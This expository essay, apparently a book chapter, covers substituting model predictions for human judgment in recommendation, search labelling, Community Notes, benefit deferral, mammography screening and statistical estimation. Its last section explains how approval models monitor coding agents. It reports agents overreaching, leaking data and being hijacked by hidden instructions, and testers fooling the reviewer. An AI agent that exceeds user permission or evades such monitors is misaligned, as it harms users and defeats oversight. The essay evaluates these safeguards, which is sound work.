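Someone at the company still has to choose which question to ask viewers. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions on a large video platform: whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. The study tested which answers helped predict whether the viewer would come back the next day. Answers to the "return" question raised the accuracy of this prediction from 78% to 83%, while answers to the "worth your time" question left it at 78%.

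They therefore built their model around the "return" question. This makes sense for a company that wants people to come back, but a viewer may expect to return to videos that waste their time. Answers to the two questions correlated at 0.63, so the questions measure overlapping but different things. Choosing between the questions is a value judgment, like the employer's choice between sales and a two-year stay.

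The researchers left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the model less accurate. They moved videos up when the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%, and down when it was below 38%. They chose the lower cut-off so that 60% of the videos below it would get a negative answer from the viewer, which meant accepting that about 40% of demotions would be mistakes.

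In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while reports of content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that two weeks is too short to show long-term value for users.

Sometimes a platform overrides its viewers' judgments. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. It pays human evaluators to judge whether videos are trustworthy or come close to breaking its rules, and trains a model to apply their judgments to every video. When YouTube began demoting such "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended ones from channels they didn't subscribe to. A model can predict the judgments of both viewers and evaluators, but YouTube has to decide which should take priority when they conflict.

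### Relevance labels in search

Search companies need to know whether a page answers a query. They have traditionally paid assessors to label pairs of queries and pages, then used the labels to compare versions of the search engine and to train it. The assessor is usually not the person who searched, and so is already guessing what someone else wanted.

In *Large Language Models Can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2023), Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft reported using language models to label search results for relevance at Bing. They collected careful feedback from real searchers and looked for a prompt that made a model's labels agree with it. The model's labels were better than those of outside workers, cost a fraction as much, and let Bing train notably better ranking systems. However, paraphrasing the prompt could change the labels' accuracy, so Bing still needs feedback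 from searchers to check them.

In 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's method, at TREC, a series of public search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. UMBRELA's labels ranked 77 submissions from 19 teams in nearly the same order as human labels did, although the human assessors were stricter. Giving assessors a model's help did not bring the ranking any closer to the fully human one. The researchers concluded that the automatic labels could replace human ones for this purpose.

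Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argued in *LLM-Based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024) that agreement about 77 existing submissions doesn't show that a language model's labels would give a better future system a higher score. They had also entered a submission designed to exploit automatic judging, and it got an artificially high score. Any team can do this by asking a language model which pages are relevant and listing those first. If the evaluators use the same model, the list looks perfect whether or not it helps a searcher.

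Ian Soboroff of NIST raised a related objection in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). When a language model's relevance labels define the ideal result, no system can score higher than that model. If a new search engine finds a useful page that the model wrongly labelled irrelevant, the engine's score falls.

Human labels also impose a ceiling. But in a traditional TREC test, the assessor who judges the pages also wrote the query, so their opinion is the standard the search engine should meet. Bing's outside workers were guessing what searchers wanted, and real searchers still supplied the standard after a model replaced those workers. Soboroff's objection is therefore stronger for TREC than for Bing.

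Later work supports the worry about using similar models to rank results and to judge them. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Balog, Metzler and Qin found preliminary evidence that AI judges significantly favour search systems built on language models, but no sign of a bias against AI-written text. The judges also had trouble detecting small differences between systems, which are often what a developer needs to measure. Developers can therefore use automatic labels to tell a strong search engine from a weak one, but they still need human labels to choose between two strong ones built on language models.

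### Community Notes

In Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too, with only people rating them, and X opened the system to AI writers that September.

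The published algorithm models each rating as

rating = μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) · *f*(note).

Here μ is an overall average, *i*(rater) reflects how generous the rater is, and the two *f* terms reflect the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The remaining term, *i*(note), measures how helpful the note is apart from its viewpoint, and must exceed a threshold. Suppose 90 of a note's 100 raters lean one way and all find it helpful, but only 2 of the 10 who lean the other way do. The plain average is 92%, but if the two groups are equally far from the centre, the model estimates that only about 60% of raters in the middle would find the note helpful. A note that 80% of each group found helpful would do better, despite its lower average.

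This is also a prediction, but it starts from real people's ratings of the note itself, whereas a system can predict a viewer's survey answer about a video without that viewer having rated it.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 the Community Notes team's own AI system, Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that volunteers' ratings made public, while using only 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a public note, 42% had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by AI. The daily number of public notes was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived, although other changes during that year may have contributed.

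Miller and colleagues work on the system they are evaluating, but Li and Bakker (2026) provide independent evidence in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among raters in the political centre and on the left, but only about 0.01 higher among those on the right.

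Even so, only 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 compared with 0.18), but the share that would have become public did not differ statistically significantly.

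These results measure broad approval, not accuracy, because raters can approve a note that is wrong. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study predates the AI writers.

### Predictions that decide what people rate

Community Writer uses predictions of people's ratings to decide which notes people get to rate, and their actual ratings then decide which notes appear. One model predicts whether a post is likely to get a public note. Other models check the drafts, including one trained to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. The table shows what happened to posts from the largest feed available to AI writers over 28 days.

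| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the feed | 682,889 |
| Passed by the model that selects posts | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Had an AI note that became public | 946 |

Raters saw a Community Writer note from this feed on about 1.3% of its posts. Most of the others probably needed no note, but the first filter also removed some posts that did. Before filtering, the feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human note became public. Afterwards it contained 55.8%, so the filter removed about a quarter of such posts from the feed.

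Another model uses a note's first ratings to predict whether it will become public. That effectively takes ten ratings, but Community Writer can delete its own note after three if the predicted chance of failure is high enough. This saves volunteers' time and helps explain why Community Writer uses so few ratings. It also means nobody learns what the next seven raters would have thought, which is the selective labels problem again. The team could measure how often the model is wrong by keeping a random sample of the notes it predicts will fail.

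The system can therefore use a prediction to stop a note but not to publish one. The employer that reads only its top 50 applications works similarly. However, a volunteer can write a note on any post the AI has skipped, while rejected applicants can't put themselves back on the shortlist.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

Nobody reviews an ordinary feed before it appears, so it is plainly automated. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies therefore depends mainly on whether showing someone a post is a "decision" with legal or similarly significant effects. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, accept that it sometimes may be, notably when it can have serious consequences for the person. (The DSA is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.)

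The guidelines don't treat every feed as a decision of this kind. The order of two holiday photos almost certainly has no significant effect. The case is stronger when a platform hides housing or job adverts from some users, or keeps showing material about self-harm to someone at risk. Ecommerce Europe, a trade group, said in comments on the draft that the board should clarify how far Article 22 applies to recommendations with no legal or similarly significant effect. The request is reasonable because a platform may not know which users a recommendation will seriously affect.

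If Article 22 applies, the user can in some cases demand human intervention. A human reviewer could hardly check several hundred posts each time someone opens an app. It would be more useful for the reviewer to examine why the system keeps recommending a particular kind of content and change the settings responsible.

The guidelines also cover feeds that don't use profiling, meaning they don't rank content by what the platform infers about the user. A platform that offers a choice should present both feeds equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one. While a user has the non-profiled feed switched on, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile them, so it could not keep training a model of what they would like.

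## Dividing decisions between people and models

Nobody could check every post in a feed, but a benefits office or an employer usually has enough staff to examine some of its cases. Deferral is a rule for sending some cases to a person and letting the system decide the rest. The organisation must choose which cases go to a person and have a way to find mistakes among the others.

### When to send a case to a person

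A system should defer a case if

expected loss if the model decides > expected loss if a person decides + cost of review.

The expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. In an invented example, a wrong decision on a benefit claim does 100 units of harm and a review takes 5 units of staff time.

| Claim | Chance the model is wrong | Chance the official is wrong | Loss if the model decides | Loss if the official decides, plus review | Who decides |
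|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal | 2% | 4% | 2 | 9 | Model |
| Payslips that don't match | 20% | 5% | 20 | 10 | Official |
| Missing records | 30% | 30% | 30 | 35 | Model |

The official can't decide the third claim any better than the model without the missing records, so a review would waste time. The agency should ask for the records. A rule based only on the model's confidence would have sent this claim to the official.

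The break-even error rate shows whether reviewing all of a tool's decisions is worthwhile, while a system that defers makes that choice case by case. The idea goes back to Chow's 1970 work on systems that may decline to answer. If declining carries a fixed penalty *c* and a mistake carries a penalty of 1, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing "learning to defer", which also takes the human expert's decisions into account. Later versions choose among several experts.

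Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show why a developer should train the model and the deferral rule together. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and the expert makes no mistakes on the larger one. A simple model trained by itself has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If the developer trains it together with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Their method treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and learns when to give it from a sample of the expert's past decisions.

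An agency that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful payment could let the model approve claims but send every proposed refusal to an official. Community Notes similarly relies on people's ratings to decide which notes are published. Sometimes the law limits the model's role, as in Colorado, where AI may not help with a review that someone has requested.

### Mistakes the model doesn't expect

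Deferral depends on the model accurately estimating its own chance of error, which is a serious weakness. If it estimates a 2% chance of error on a claim when the true chance is 40%, it decides the claim itself and no official sees it.

The employer with 1,000 applicants might ask recruiters to read every application near the cut-off, where the tool's predictions are least certain. The recruiters would then read the application at rank 71 but not the one at rank 800 whose dates the parser had misread, because the tool rated that applicant as weak with high confidence. The Robodebt software did not measure uncertainty, so it could not have deferred the cases it got wrong to a person.

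Developers can test whether a model's confidence is calibrated. If it is, the model should be wrong in about 5% of the cases where it estimates a 5% chance of error. But a model can pass this test on average and still be overconfident about an unusual group. It may also lack the information that would reveal the mistake. Mozannar and Sontag point out that an expert may have information the model lacks, and that the model then has to decide when to defer without it.

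### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence on dividing work this way. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or a system in which software determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

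The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the scan before switching on the marks.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results, including interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table combines results from the two papers.

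| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists in the trial did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced these cancers. It does show that AI is unlikely to have raised the rate by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

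The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but prevented only about 11 from appearing between screenings, if it prevented any. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that most often leads to unnecessary treatment.

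The trial changed both the number of readings and the information radiologists had. Removing a second reader can't by itself increase the number of cancers found, so the improvement probably came from the scores and marks. Radiologists also used their own judgment. Their instructions were to call back every woman whose scan was in the highest-risk group, about 1% of scans, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. Most of the radiologists were very experienced, and they learned from follow-up tests whether the women they called back had cancer.

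The trial's results support letting a model decide how much human attention a case gets. They don't show what happens when no person reviews a case, because a radiologist read every scan.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial did test this by having radiologists read only about a third of the scans while software cleared the rest as low-risk, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But 14.8% more women were called back for further tests, and the trial did not show that this increase was acceptably small. Cancers found and callbacks rose by about the same proportion, so a woman who was called back was about as likely to have cancer as before.

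In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Norwegian researchers used old scans to estimate how many cancers software would miss if it cleared the scans with the lowest scores. If it had cleared the lowest-scoring 70%, it would have missed 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

That is a small share, but it leaves out the cancers that radiologists missed. Another Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, tested the version of the software used in the Swedish trial. It gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that people already find at screening (93.5%), but to almost the same share of interval cancers (44.5%). Some interval cancers would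 have been invisible on the scan, so no software could have flagged them all. Even so, a developer who tests a deferral rule only on mistakes that people have caught will overestimate its safety.

A threshold that works in one place may fail in another. When Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites without affecting patients' care, the data there differed enough from the earlier test data that researchers had to reset the thresholds, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. More evidence should come from a trial in England in which nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

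### Correcting an average with a few human judgments

An organisation may want to estimate a total or an average, such as the share of claims its officials would approve. It can run a simulator on every claim, have officials judge a few, and use their judgements to correct the simulator's estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method and showed that its margins of error are valid whatever model supplies the predictions.

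Suppose a simulator approves 70% of 10,000 claims. Officials also judge 400 of them, chosen at random.

| | Officials approve | Officials refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator approves | 256 | 32 | 288 |
| Simulator refuses | 8 | 104 | 112 |
| Total | 264 | 136 | 400 |

On these 400 claims, the simulator approves 72% and the officials approve 66%, so the simulator's approval rate is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 64%.

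The simulator approved 72% of the sample but only 70% of all the claims, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly stronger claims than usual. The corrected estimate adjusts the officials' 66% for this. Its margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the officials' figure alone. Without the simulator, officials would have had to judge about 850 claims to get the same precision.

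*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula:

(λ/*U*) Σ *g* + (1/*L*) Σ (*Z* − λ*g*).

Here *g* is the simulator's verdict and *Z* is the human one, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The first sum covers the *U* cases that only the simulator has judged, and the second covers the *L* cases that people have judged too. The example uses λ = 1. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the simulator is biased, because the second sum measures and removes the bias.

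A poor simulator can still add so much noise that the result is less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing λ from the data. If the simulator is useless, λ falls towards 0 and the formula relies on the human labels.

The sample has to be random. If officials choose 400 claims that look odd, the simulator's bias on those claims may be very different from its bias on the rest. The labels also have to be recent, because officials' views can change. The result estimates what officials would approve, which may not be what claimants are entitled to.

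None of this corrects any single decision. If the sample is typical, then of the 10,000 claims, the simulator has approved about 800 that officials would refuse and refused about 200 that they would approve. The agency knows that it has approved about 600 too many, but it doesn't know which decisions are wrong, and the 200 people still have no benefits. Making the simulator stricter until it approved exactly 64% would correct the total, but it would probably also refuse more people whom officials would have approved.

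The method is therefore useful for setting a budget or comparing two versions of a tool.

### Random audits of rejections

An employer can look for confident mistakes by having recruiters read a random sample of the applications its tool rejected. If a share *p* of the rejections are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one wrong rejection is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 2% of the rejections are wrong, a random sample of 150 files has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Reading the sample takes 12.5 hours at five minutes per file, compared with 79 hours for all 950 rejected applications. If only 1% are wrong, the firm needs to read about 300 files for the same chance.

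Recruiters also have to recognise a mistake when they see one. If they spot only 60% of wrong rejections, the chance of finding at least one in 150 files falls to about 84%, and the firm would need to read about 250 files to bring it back to 95%. They should read the files without seeing the tool's scores, which could influence them. If they find no mistakes in 150 files, the firm can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 2%, and even that assumes its recruiters are good at spotting errors.

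If 2% of 950 rejections are wrong, 19 people were wrongly rejected. The sample will include about three of them, so an audit that corrects only the errors in the sample leaves about 16 people wrongly rejected. The audit helps those 16 only if the firm traces the cause, such as a parser that misreads dates, then fixes it and scores everyone again.

A random sample can also include too few files from the group where most mistakes occur. Suppose 95 of the 950 rejected applicants have career gaps, and all 19 mistakes are among them. A random sample of 150 files would include about 15 of these applicants and three of the mistakes. If the firm instead reads 75 files from applicants with gaps and 75 from the others, it can expect to find about 15 mistakes.

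The firm would then have to adjust its estimate of the overall error rate, because it deliberately read more files from one group. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) automates a version of this by collecting human labels more often where the models' predictions are less certain, then reweighting the results to keep the estimate unbiased. An employer worried about high-confidence mistakes should still have recruiters read a reasonable number of the files the tool rates as easy.

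### Models that approve a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software for a user. It can delete files or publish private data, so developers made agents ask the user before running risky commands. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a model that can approve these commands in the user's place.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets an agent take harmless actions, such as reading a file, without a check. A fast filter either allows any other action or passes it to a second stage, where a model reasons about it before deciding whether to allow it. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

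| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't give permission to overwrite their history. The model was trying to predict what the user would allow, which is a form of simulated feedback.

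The approving model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't persuade the model to make a bad decision. This precaution is sensible because written rationales made human evaluators in the MIT Solve experiment more likely to agree with a model.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. To see how carefully people check, a research company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

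Only six testers blocked a command that the model allowed, so requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Users with something at stake may be more careful, and they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. That suggests people can review an agent's work when they get a few important questions instead of hundreds of small ones.

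Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the approving model. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and another model graded the harm. In deliberate attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the approving model's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

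OpenAI's system confines its agent, Codex, to a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the restricted area and 720 go to the reviewer, which denies seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of these and asks the user about the other three, so a person gets three requests instead of 720.

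In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached and 99.3% of those in which hidden instructions had hijacked it. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This suggests the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but it is poor evidence of safety if those users were approving almost everything. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

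Both systems return some cases to a person, and neither relies only on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty to choose them. Anthropic's system stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in one session. Repeated denials are easy to count, and they can reveal that something is wrong even if the model is confident about each decision. But this safeguard can't catch a dangerous action that the model approves, because approvals don't add to the count.

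People still decide what the approving model should block. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested 23 models on invented agent actions covered by 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules helped every model catch more violations. One model caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and needlessly interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. Writing such examples may be a better use of people's time than approving actions themselves. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools, but has released the data and rules so that others can check the results.

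A user can reasonably let a model approve actions on their own computer, because the user owns the files and bears most of the risk. An employer letting a model reject applicants is different, because the applicants never agreed to the arrangement. Some commands on a user's computer also affect other people, for instance by changing a server that a whole company uses. Anthropic still recommends that users review such high-stakes changes themselves.
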